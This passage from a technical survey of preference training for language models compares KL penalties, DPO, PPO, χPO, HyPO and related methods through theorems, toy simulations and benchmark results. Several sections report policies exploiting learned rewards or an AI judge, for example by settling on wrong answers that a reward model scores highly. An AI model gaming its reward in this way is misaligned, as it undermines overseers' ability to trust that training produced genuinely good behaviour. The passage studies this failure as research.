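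Theorem 4.2 uses the limit on movement to bound the loss in quality. If the reward model has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, the loss is at most of the order of $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}=2R'/\beta$. The loss can come only from reward errors on responses that the trained policy or the best policy produces. Local coverage limits how many times more often either policy produces any given response than the reference does, so the mean squared error on its responses can exceed $\varepsilon$ by at most that factor.

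The guarantee depends on both the penalty and the limit on rewards. If the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, PPO would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas the reward implied by a DPO policy has no natural limit.

A guarantee of the same form also holds without a separate reward model. The paper derives it for DPO with the 40-nat limit, or its equivalent for other settings, imposed directly on the policy. This result is the theoretical case for HyPO, the paper's algorithm, which is DPO with an added KL penalty on unlabelled responses.

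Bounded KL is still a weak restriction, as Song and colleagues warn. A response contributes its probability times its log ratio to the divergence, so its probability ratio can be as large as about $\exp(\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}/\pi(y\mid x))$. For a response that the policy gives half the time, a bound of 40 nats allows a ratio of around $e^{80}$, or $5\times10^{34}$. The policy that is optimal for a bounded reward cannot reach that ratio, but its ratios can still approach $e^{40}$, about $2\times10^{17}$.

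Suppose the reference policy would write a certain response once in 1.6 quadrillion samples (a probability of $e^{-35}$). The true reward of every response is $-1$, and the reward model is wrong only about this one, which it scores $+1$. Its mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is only about $2.5\times10^{-15}$. Yet with $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy for the reward model gives that response 99.3% of the time. The policy's reverse KL is 34.7 nats, which is within the limit. Theorem 4.2 still holds, but its upper bound on the loss is in the tens of millions.

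A real PPO run would be very unlikely to sample such a response, so it might never reach the optimum that the theorem describes. The lemma also idealises training by assuming that the policy is optimal on every prompt in the distribution, while real training uses a finite set of prompts.

### A stronger penalty

Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty cannot guarantee good results merely because the reference covers one good policy well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a result of this kind. They hold that a robust method should do nearly as well as any policy that the reference covers, however badly it covers the others. They measure the coverage of a policy by its average probability ratio:

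$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Their illustrative example has four responses and no prompt. With 100 labelled pairs, the reference gives $a_0$ 50% of the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ 0.5% each, and $a_3$ the remaining 49%. The true rewards are 0.5 for $a_0$, 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for the other two. The reward model can learn only these rewards or the same rewards with those of $a_1$ and $a_2$ swapped.

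There is about a 13% chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears among the 200 labelled responses. In that case, both reward models fit the labels equally well, and training may produce the wrong one. With $\beta=0.05$, the resulting policies are as follows.

| Policy | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Optimal with a KL penalty | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.995 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
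| Optimal with KL and chi-squared penalties | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The KL penalty lets the policy switch from $a_0$, a response that the data covers well, to one that no labeller saw. The switch requires a KL divergence of only about 5.3 nats. The resulting policy is the exact optimum for the learned reward, so both DPO and perfectly optimised PPO would produce it. Computing the penalty on the policy's own responses does not prevent the switch.

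A larger $\beta$ would restrain the policy when the reward model is wrong, but also when it is right. Huang and colleagues extend the example with a second prompt and prove that no choice of $\beta$ resolves this conflict. With $n$ labelled pairs, the loss under a KL penalty shrinks no faster than $1/\ln n$, whereas their alternative achieves $1/\sqrt{n}$. Increasing $n$ from 100 to 10,000 halves $1/\ln n$ and divides $1/\sqrt{n}$ by ten.

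Their alternative adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Apart from a constant, chi-squared averages the probability ratio itself, since $C^\pi = 1+2D_{\chi^2}$, and so it penalises extreme ratios far more than KL, which averages the logarithm. It also matches the way in which reward errors spread. If $e(x,y)$ is the reward model's error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

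$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}[e(x,y)]\big| \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(x,y)^2]}$$

Limiting chi-squared therefore limits how much the policy can magnify errors that were small on the reference's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times as likely as the reference does. With the chi-squared term, the limit is on the order of $1+1/\beta$, or 21.

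The chi-squared term protects against the bad outcome, but it also lowers the reward when training settles on the correct reward model. In the example, the policy with only a KL penalty would then have earned nearly 1, and the more cautious policy about 0.53.

Huang and colleagues add the term to DPO by replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio $z$ in the loss with $z+\log z$. They tested the method, χPO, on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. At a common setting ($\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. With $\beta=0.005$ and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%.

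χPO uses no prompt-only data, so sampling unlabelled responses is not the only route to a guarantee. But its theorem assumes a limit on the probability ratios of every policy that training could choose. In practice the algorithm clips values only on the stored pairs, which does not directly restrain responses outside them.

The two sets of results are compatible. Song and colleagues show that online training with a KL penalty has a guarantee at least as good as DPO's, and Huang and colleagues show that this guarantee can be too weak to help. In the four-response example, no policy can move more than 5.3 nats from the reference, so every policy falls within a 40-nat limit and the local and global constants are both 200. The wrong reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference's responses, so the bound on the loss in Theorem 4.2 is around 20, although rewards range from 0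 to 1.

The penalty excludes more policies when responses are long. With 100-token responses, some policies are more than 1,000 nats from the reference. A penalty that limits the distance to 40 nats rules out this extreme drift but still permits a great deal of drift.

### What extra prompts reduce

None of these arguments needs new prompts. Song and colleagues even define online training as sampling responses to the preference data's own prompts. Li and colleagues bring prompts in by splitting the loss in reward into three sources of error:

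- $\varepsilon_r$, the largest error that the reward model makes on any prompt and response;
- $\varepsilon_a$, the error from judging a policy on a few responses instead of its full distribution of responses;
- $\varepsilon_s$, the error from using a finite set of prompts instead of the full distribution of prompts.

| Training data for the policy | Limit on the lost reward |
|---|---|
| Stored pairs, a simplified stand-in for DPO | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s+2\varepsilon_a$ |
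| Fresh responses to the preference data's prompts | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s$ |
| Fresh responses to a larger set of new prompts | The same form, with a smaller $\varepsilon_s$ |

Fresh responses remove $\varepsilon_a$, assuming the policy samples enough of them. Extra prompts reduce only $\varepsilon_s$. Neither improves the reward model, which needs more or better labels. Proposition 1 covers the first two rows of the table. Li and colleagues argue for the last row by analogy but do not prove it separately, and they test the idea in simulations.

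The proposition sets $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Prompt-only data might therefore help for a different reason, because more prompts give a better estimate of the average reward whether or not they restrain the policy.

Its definitions are also very conservative. The prompt error $\varepsilon_s$ is the worst case over all policies and all rewards between 0 and 1, including a reward that is 0 on every prompt in the sample and 1 on every other prompt. When almost every prompt is unique, this worst case stays close to 1 however many prompts developers collect. Because $\varepsilon_r$ is the worst error on any prompt, adding prompts that the reward model scores inaccurately cannot loosen the bound, though it could make a real policy worse.

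### How many prompts, how many responses

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace the worst case with quantities that developers can partly calculate. They consider $n$ prompts drawn from those the policy will face, and $K$ responses to each. The reward model scores each response between 0 and 1, and the KL penalty uses log ratios clipped to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, a common way to stop rare extreme values from destabilising training. The theorem bounds the difference between the objective measured on this sample and the true objective, which uses the true reward and an unclipped penalty.

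The error has three parts: sampling, reward and clipping. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sampling error is no more than

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

Extra prompts shrink both parts of the bound, while extra responses shrink only the part that contains $K$. With $\beta=0.05$, clipping at 10 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05, the bound takes these values.

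| Prompts | Responses to each | Total responses | Sampling error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.140 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 0.108 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 0.044 |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the bound much more than generating ten times as many responses per prompt, although both give the same total number of responses. Even unlimited responses to the original 1,000 prompts would lower the bound only to 0.094, because those prompts may not be typical of the rest. If every response takes the same amount of computation, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt. But processing a prompt also takes computation. Tang and colleagues calculate that if it takes eight times as much as generating a response, about four responses per prompt is best.

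A similar bound applies to the penalty alone. With 1,000 prompts and four responses each, the measured average of the clipped log ratio is within 1.4 nats of its true average over all prompts, and with 10,000 prompts it is within 0.44 nats. More prompts therefore make it harder for a policy to look close to the reference on the sample but be far from it elsewhere.

These figures hold for a fixed policy, meaning one chosen without looking at the sampled prompts. A policy trained on those prompts could fit their peculiarities, so Theorem 2, the bound for learned policies, adds a complexity term inside both square roots. This term is a KL divergence between distributions over model weights, not over responses, and it measures how much the choice of weights depended on the sample. Picking the best of 20 existing checkpoints adds at most $\ln 20$, about 3, and raises the bound from 0.14 to 0.19.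 Full training could add far more. A complexity of 1,000 would raise the bound to about 2.1, which is more than the full range of the reward.

Clipping introduces an error that more data does not reduce. A response with a log ratio of 35, like the one in the quadrillion-sample example, should lose 1.75 points at $\beta=0.05$. Clipping the log ratio at 10 reduces the deduction to 0.5, so it weakens the penalty most on the responses that have drifted furthest.

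### Prompts that nobody labelled

The remaining error comes from the reward model. Tang and colleagues compare the objective under the learned reward with the objective under the true reward, for the same policy. Both contain the same KL penalty, which cancels, so the difference between them is the reward model's average error on the policy's responses.

The learned reward can therefore be badly wrong on prompt-only data of a kind that no one has labelled. The penalty needs no labels, so it stays exact there, apart from sampling noise and any clipping.

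The reward error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by two factors. One factor, the square root of Huang and colleagues' average probability ratio at the worst prompt, measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the reference's. In the three-response example, this factor is 1.4 for the policy that moves to $y_1$ and 6.4 for the one that drifts to $y_3$.

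The other factor measures the mismatch between prompts. If $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of labelled prompts and $\rho$ that of the prompts in use, it is

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}$$

Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, and the prompts within each category are otherwise alike. The sum can then run over the two categories, and the factor is $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.1+0.5^2/0.9}$, which is about 1.67. If 1% of the labelled prompts were mathematics, the factor would be about 5. With no labelled mathematics, the factor is unbounded and the theorem gives no guarantee.

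In the theorem, $\rho$ describes the prompts on which the policy is judged. If developers add unlabelled mathematics prompts to PPO, the factor stays at 1.67, because the labelled share is still 10% and the share in use is still 50%. To lower the factor to 1, they would have to collect labels until mathematics made up half of the preference data.

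## Toy problems with known answers

In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward themselves, so they can work out the best possible policy, measure how far a trained policy falls short of it, and check whether the true reward justified each increase in a response's probability. They can also measure the reward model's error on every response, which is impossible with a real language model because nobody knows the reward that people would give to each one.

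### Eight prompts and eight responses

Xu and colleagues built a simulation to check Theorem 4.1, their result that DPO has solutions PPO cannot reach. The simulation has eight numbered prompts and eight numbered responses, and the best response to each prompt is the one with the same number. The preference data covers only a few pairs for each prompt. Small neural networks serve as the policy and the reward model.

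DPO made some responses that never appear in the data more likely than under the reference policy, raising the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also wrongly gave high scores to some responses outside the data. PPO still kept those responses rare and learned the best policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

They report no PPO run without the penalty, so it is uncertain how much the penalty contributed. The penalty would not always prevent such an increase. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under the penalty would also raise a response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 if the reward model scored it just 0.09 points above all the others.

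*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar drift in a second toy problem, where the model writes sequences. Each response is a path through a small tree with three choices at every step, and the data contains a single labelled pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC, which all train on stored pairs, moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data.

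Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, suspect that the effect depends on an extreme feature of Xu and colleagues' design, in which every response except the best is equally bad. Their version has 20 prompts and 20 responses, and quality declines gradually with distance from the best response. The best response beats its neighbour about 65% of the time and a response two places away about 92% of the time. They trained with DPO after removing a random share of the prompt–response combinations from the data. The average reward was 4.28 with nothing removed, 3.98 with 20% removed and 4.71 with 40% removed, so removing data did no consistent harm.

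This is weak evidence that DPO is safe. Ma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, ten times the value Xu and colleagues use for language models, and they did not run PPO for comparison. They agree that PPO's advantage in the original simulation came from the penalty, because the reward model there had the same problem as DPO.

Song and colleagues also simulated a larger version of their example in which DPO correctly favours an unlabelled response. It had 100 responses, each with 16 features that determine its reward, and 10,000 labels for pairs among the first 50. The best response was among the 50 unlabelled ones. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made it more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Song and colleagues then removed the features, so that a label on one response carried no information about any other. DPO still raised the average probability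 of the unlabelled responses, even though there was no longer any reason to think they were good.

That last result may depend on the set-up. With a separate score for each response and a uniform starting policy, plain DPO steps would make the unlabelled responses less likely on average, as they did in the three-response example.

### Bandits with new prompts

All of these simulations keep the prompts fixed. Li and colleagues vary them using contextual bandits, in which a policy sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward. The situation stands for a prompt and the action for a response.

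In their linear bandit, a prompt $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the four responses are $a=0,1,2,3$. The true reward is

$$r(s,a) = (a+1)\cos(\pi s) + \frac{2\sin(\pi s)}{a+1}$$

The best response is $a=3$ for prompts below about 0.35 and $a=0$ for the rest. A policy that always chose it would earn 1.86 on average, compared with 0.66 for choosing at random.

Li and colleagues generated 20 labelled pairs and compared three methods. DPO used the pairs directly. The second method fitted a reward model to the pairs and then trained the policy on the same 20 prompts, using that model's scores for the policy's own responses. The third used the same procedure but trained the policy on up to 200 new prompts instead. Because there were only a few possible responses, the second and third methods could average over all of them exactly instead of sampling.

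They also ran a version in which the policy's features differ from those that determine the reward, and a harder bandit with neural networks. In the neural bandit, each prompt is a list of 50 numbers and there are ten responses. The data consists of 50 labelled pairs and up to 500 new prompts. The table gives the gap between the trained policy's average reward and the best possible one, so lower is better.

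| Bandit | DPO | Old prompts | New prompts, 2× as many | New prompts, 5× | New prompts, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0651 | 0.0647 | 0.0652 |
| Linear, mismatched features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2676 | 0.2653 | 0.2685 |
| Neural | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1967 | 0.1923 | 0.1855 |

New prompts helped most in the neural bandit, where they cut the gap from 0.323 to 0.1855. The first 100 new prompts, twice the number of labelled ones, produced more than 90% of that improvement. In the linear bandits, the gain from new prompts was small and did not grow with their number. Each figure is an average over ten runs after dropping the best and the worst. Li and colleagues give no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

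Results on the linear bandits improved mainly when Li and colleagues replaced DPO with a reward model and fresh responses to the old prompts. Fresh responses can help by themselves. In other bandits with a known reward, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that sampling more often from recent policies gives better results from the same total amount of data.

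With mismatched features, however, much of the improvement probably came from the reward model. It had the correct features, whereas DPO had to fit the labels using the policy's features, which cannot reproduce the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that in this situation, training with a reward model can still find the best policy the features allow, while DPO may not, even with fresh responses.

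*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns to favour the first over the third, but this makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely, so the average reward falls.

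### Where the gain comes from

The KL penalty can explain very little of the improvement in Li and colleagues' bandits. They set $\beta$ to 0.01 and used a reference policy that chooses uniformly at random. With four responses, the KL divergence from a uniform policy is at most $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, so the penalty is at most 0.014 points. With ten responses, the maximum is 0.023. A uniform policy also has no learned skill for the penalty to preserve.

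The new prompts helped because the reward model generalised. In the linear bandits it had the right features and only two numbers to learn, so 20 labels gave it some information about every prompt between 0 and 1. A policy trained on 20 prompts may still behave poorly between them, and training it on new prompts teaches it what the reward model has learned about those regions. In Li and colleagues' plots for the mismatched bandit, DPO matches the best policy near the labelled prompts but the methods with a reward model do better elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

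This is the prompt-sampling error from their theory, and adding prompts reduces it even when $\beta$ is zero. Reducing it is a form of regularisation in the broad sense, because the policy fits the peculiarities of a few prompts less closely. But the constraint on the policy comes from the learned reward and is only as good as that reward. The new prompts were unlabelled but came from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

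### Mistakes that prompts share

When a reward makes mistakes, extra prompts can help or harm. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a checker that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant. Because there were only 100 possible answers, they could compute the model's full distribution at every step.

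Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. Each wrong answer earned a reward on one problem and nothing on the other 63, and because all the problems share the same weights, training on those 63 made it less likely. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, nothing made it less likely, and the final share averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

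The researchers then gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer now made almost no difference, which confirms that the effect depends on shared weights.

So prompts can regularise a policy through the reward alone, provided that the reward's errors differ from prompt to prompt. A learned reward model may often not meet this condition. For example, if it scores long answers too highly on every prompt, each new prompt will reinforce the same error.

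The KL penalty made the results worse in this experiment. When every problem had its own wrong answer, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under the penalty's optimal policy, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. The penalty therefore preserved the original mix of right and wrong answers, which would have improved without it.

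### An arithmetic puzzle

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, tested a small language model (124 million parameters) on a task closer to ordinary text generation. The model must combine $N$ numbers to reach a target $K$. For the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, one correct response is "4+6=10,10-2=8,8\*3=24". The true reward is 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for a response that is correct only in format, and 0 for anything else.

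Two combinations, three numbers with a target of 18 and four numbers with a target of 27, never appeared in training and served as the out-of-distribution prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 43.5% of new puzzles with combinations seen in training and 8.8% of the out-of-distribution puzzles.

Here the reward model generalised poorly. Zhang and colleagues used it to pick the best of several responses to each prompt. On familiar puzzles, choosing from five responses gave 60% accuracy, close to the 61.9% achieved with the true reward. On unfamiliar puzzles, choosing from 20 responses gave 26.9% accuracy with the true reward but only 12.7% with the reward model.

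PPO with the true reward steadily improved accuracy on both kinds of puzzle. With the learned reward and no regularisation, accuracy soon dropped to zero as the policy settled on wrong answers that scored well. In one case the reward model gave 3.3 points to a response that ended at 22 instead of 24.

The KL penalty did not solve the problem. With a strong penalty the policy stopped learning, and with a weak one accuracy still fell. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which exploited an AI judge about as much at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

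Zhang and colleagues instead restricted the policy's vocabulary. At each step, they found the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the reference model's probability. If a response contained any token outside that set, its reward became −40. Like the KL penalty, this rule works on the policy's own responses and needs no labels, but it limits which tokens the policy may use, not how often. The policy could always choose an allowed token that the reference model picks 5% of the time without being penalised. Under a KL penalty, that choice would add 3 nats of divergence.

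The restriction delayed the decline. Accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. Even with the best $\beta$, DPO did no better on unfamiliar puzzles than the fine-tuned model it started from.

### From toy problems to language models

When a policy has only ten possible responses, training can sample all of them often or average over them exactly, so a penalty can act on any that become too likely. A language model has far too many possible responses for either, so the bandit problems don't test how well a penalty handles responses that sampling misses.

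The bandits may also make the penalty look less useful than it is. Their reference policy chooses at random, while a fine-tuned language model already writes competent answers, so staying close to it has some value. The puzzle has a better reference policy, but its model learned only arithmetic puzzles, so it had no other abilities to forget.

None of these experiments varies the prompts and the penalty together. Li and colleagues changed the prompts but kept $\beta$ at 0.01, and Zhang and colleagues changed the penalty without comparing sets of prompts. Testing whether the penalty itself restrains a policy on unlabelled responses requires adding the penalty to DPO without the learned reward.

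## Adding the penalty to offline preference training

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds the KL penalty to DPO without a learned reward. Song and colleagues designed it as a practical version of DPO with a limit on reverse KL, the method their guarantee covers. During training, HyPO computes the penalty on fresh responses that nobody labels or scores.

### How HyPO works

HyPO minimises the DPO loss plus a weighted KL divergence:

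$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and compute the DPO loss on them.
2. Take a batch of prompts from the same dataset, ignore the stored responses, and have the current policy write two new responses to each prompt.
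3. Compute the log ratio of policy to reference probability for each new response, and use these ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence.
4. Update the policy with the gradient of the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the gradient of the KL divergence.

In the third part, the software treats each log ratio as a fixed number, which avoids the mistake of differentiating the sampled estimate directly. To reduce noise, Song and colleagues also subtract from each response's log ratio the log ratio of the other response to the same prompt. The estimated gradient for one prompt is then

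$$\tfrac12\big(\rho_\theta(y_1)-\rho_\theta(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

A training step therefore lowers the probability of whichever response has gained more relative to the reference and raises that of the other.

The label-free part of the DPO loss also pulls two log ratios together, but for the stored responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that, early in training, this part is roughly proportional to the squared difference between the two log ratios. If both responses came from the current policy, the average gradient of this squared difference would point in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL. With stored responses, the two gradients agree only while the policy is close to the reference. In their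 simulation with four possible responses, the gradients diverged as $\beta$ became small and could even point in opposite directions.

For summarisation, Song and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and $\lambda$ to 0.0001. At a divergence of 27 nats, the penalty adds 0.0027 to the loss, whereas the DPO loss starts at 0.69. The two gradients are closer in size. A labelled pair's gradient starts with a weight of 0.025, which falls to 0.0024 once the difference between the two implied rewards reaches 3. In the penalty's gradient, two fresh responses whose log ratios differ by 20 nats receive a weight of 0.001. The penalty therefore matters more as the policy fits the labels and its responses move away from the reference.

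### Results on summaries

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then trained it for one pass through about 93,000 labelled pairs. GPT-4 compared 600 of the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

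| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The penalty reduced the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, far more than the variation between seeds. The evidence that it improved quality is weaker. The larger model's gain in win rate is more than five times its standard error, but the smaller model's is only about twice, which is not strong evidence with three runs.

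Song and colleagues measured the divergence on validation posts and found that a penalty computed on training prompts also restrained the policy on unseen prompts. But those posts came from the same source as the training data, so the result doesn't extend to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

HyPO still let the policy move far from the reference. A divergence of 49 nats over a summary of at most 53 tokens means the policy makes each token, on average, at least 2.5 times as probable as the reference does. The divergence also exceeds the 40 nats that the theorem would allow for this $\beta$ if rewards were bounded by 1. Developers choose $\lambda$ by experiment, so the algorithm does not enforce the limit its guarantee depends on.

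In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five passes through the same pairs, again with three seeds, and measured reverse KL on 300 validation examples. HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO, which they interpret as less overfitting. But HyPO's loss penalises reverse KL, so this result shows only that the penalty continues to limit divergence. They report no win rates for the longer runs, so it is unclear whether HyPO's summaries remain better.

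Both methods used the same $\beta$ in the main comparison, so DPO with a larger $\beta$ or a shorter run might have gained some of the same benefit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate is below the published results for PPO on this task.

### Results on chat

For general chat, Song and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well, and trained only its last four layers. They used preference data from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses rated by an AI model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline model, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten.

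| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 25.3% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 28.4% | 30.9% | 7.75 |
| HyPO | 30.7% | 32.2% | 8.09 |

HyPO improved on DPO in all three columns, but on MT-Bench it only avoided DPO's decline. The average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, at 65.1 before training, 65.3 after DPO and 65.5 after HyPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both methods lowered the original model's score by about one point.

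These results do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because Song and colleagues added 0.02 per token of response length to the log ratio. For a 300-token answer, this adds 6 to the penalised quantity. HyPO's advantage could therefore come partly from discouraging long answers. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does not rule this out, because it corrects the judge's scores and not the training. Song and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor the KL divergence for this experiment.

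HyPO's summarisation and chat experiments both took the prompts for the penalty from the preference data, so they test what unlabelled responses add to DPO but not what new prompts would add.

### A partial replication

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses the same sampled penalty in another method, Preference Maximum Likelihood Estimation (PMLE). PMLE removes the reference policy from the preference loss, so it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one regardless of how likely either was before training. Only the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to the reference. The paper's theoretical guarantee for PMLE leaves out this penalty.

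On the same summarisation task, PMLE reduced the reverse KL from 64.4 to 31.4 nats with Pythia 2.8B and raised the win rate from 47.3% to 49.1%. With Pythia 6.9B, the reverse KL fell from 54.5 to 24.2 nats and the win rate rose from 55.6% to 59.0%. These changes are in the same direction as HyPO's, but the penalty may not explain them. PMLE used a third of DPO's learning rate and batches eight times as large. In one pass through the data, it therefore made smaller updates and about one eighth as many, which would limit drift even without a penalty.

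With the 6.9B model, PPO ended almost exactly as far from the reference as PMLE, at 24.4 nats, but its win rate was 82.0%, which was 23 points higher. PPO had a learned reward and trained for about two and a half days, compared with six hours for PMLE. The two methods also used different randomness settings when generating text, which could affect both the distance and the win rate. Even so, the result suggests that most of PPO's advantage in this experiment did not come from staying close to the reference.

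PMLE also did better than DPO on chat, scoring 53.2% against 44.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. But the listed KL coefficient for that run is zero, so the penalty cannot explain the gain. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise improved chat scores by weakening the reference's influence. Their method is also called HyPO, for Hybrid-DPO, but it samples no responses. It ignores the reference on pairs where the reference assigns more probability to the rejected response, because DPO otherwise stops learning from such a pair before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. Chat scores therefore do not consistently improve with a stronger tie to the reference.

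An explicit KL term has also failed to help in a different setting. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies models deliberately trained to have hidden biases. DPO had preserved the models' knowledge of a subject better than supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers suspected that its link to the reference model was responsible. They added a reverse KL term to supervised fine-tuning, but the knowledge score changed by no more than 0.015, compared with gains of 0.09 to 0.12 from DPO. This is a reason not to attribute every benefit of preference training to KL regularisation, though it does not contradict HyPO, which adds the penalty to a different loss.

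### Treating all unseen responses as one

Sampling is the slowest part of HyPO. Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text typically takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on it. Their algorithm, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), is designed to restore DPO's full label-free regulariser without generating any text.

For each prompt, PRO combines every response outside the labelled pair into a single "hyper response", $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is easy to calculate because all probabilities sum to one:

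$$\pi_\theta(\mathcal{H}) = 1-\pi_\theta(y_w)-\pi_\theta(y_l)$$

Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and $r_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the same quantity for the hyper response. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;-\;\tfrac12\sum_{i\in\{w,l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r_i-r_{\mathcal{H}})+\log\sigma(r_{\mathcal{H}}-r_i)\big]$$

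The first term is the DPO loss. The other terms treat each labelled response as tied with the hyper response, as if labellers had chosen each half the time. These terms grow when the probabilities of both labelled responses fall together.

Guo and colleagues prove that, when an optimal policy exists, grouping the responses does not change the best probabilities for the labelled pair. Grouping also fixes the total probability of the unseen responses, but not how the policy divides that total among them. They consider this a minor drawback, because most unseen responses start with extremely low probabilities and the fixed total prevents any one of these probabilities from growing indefinitely.

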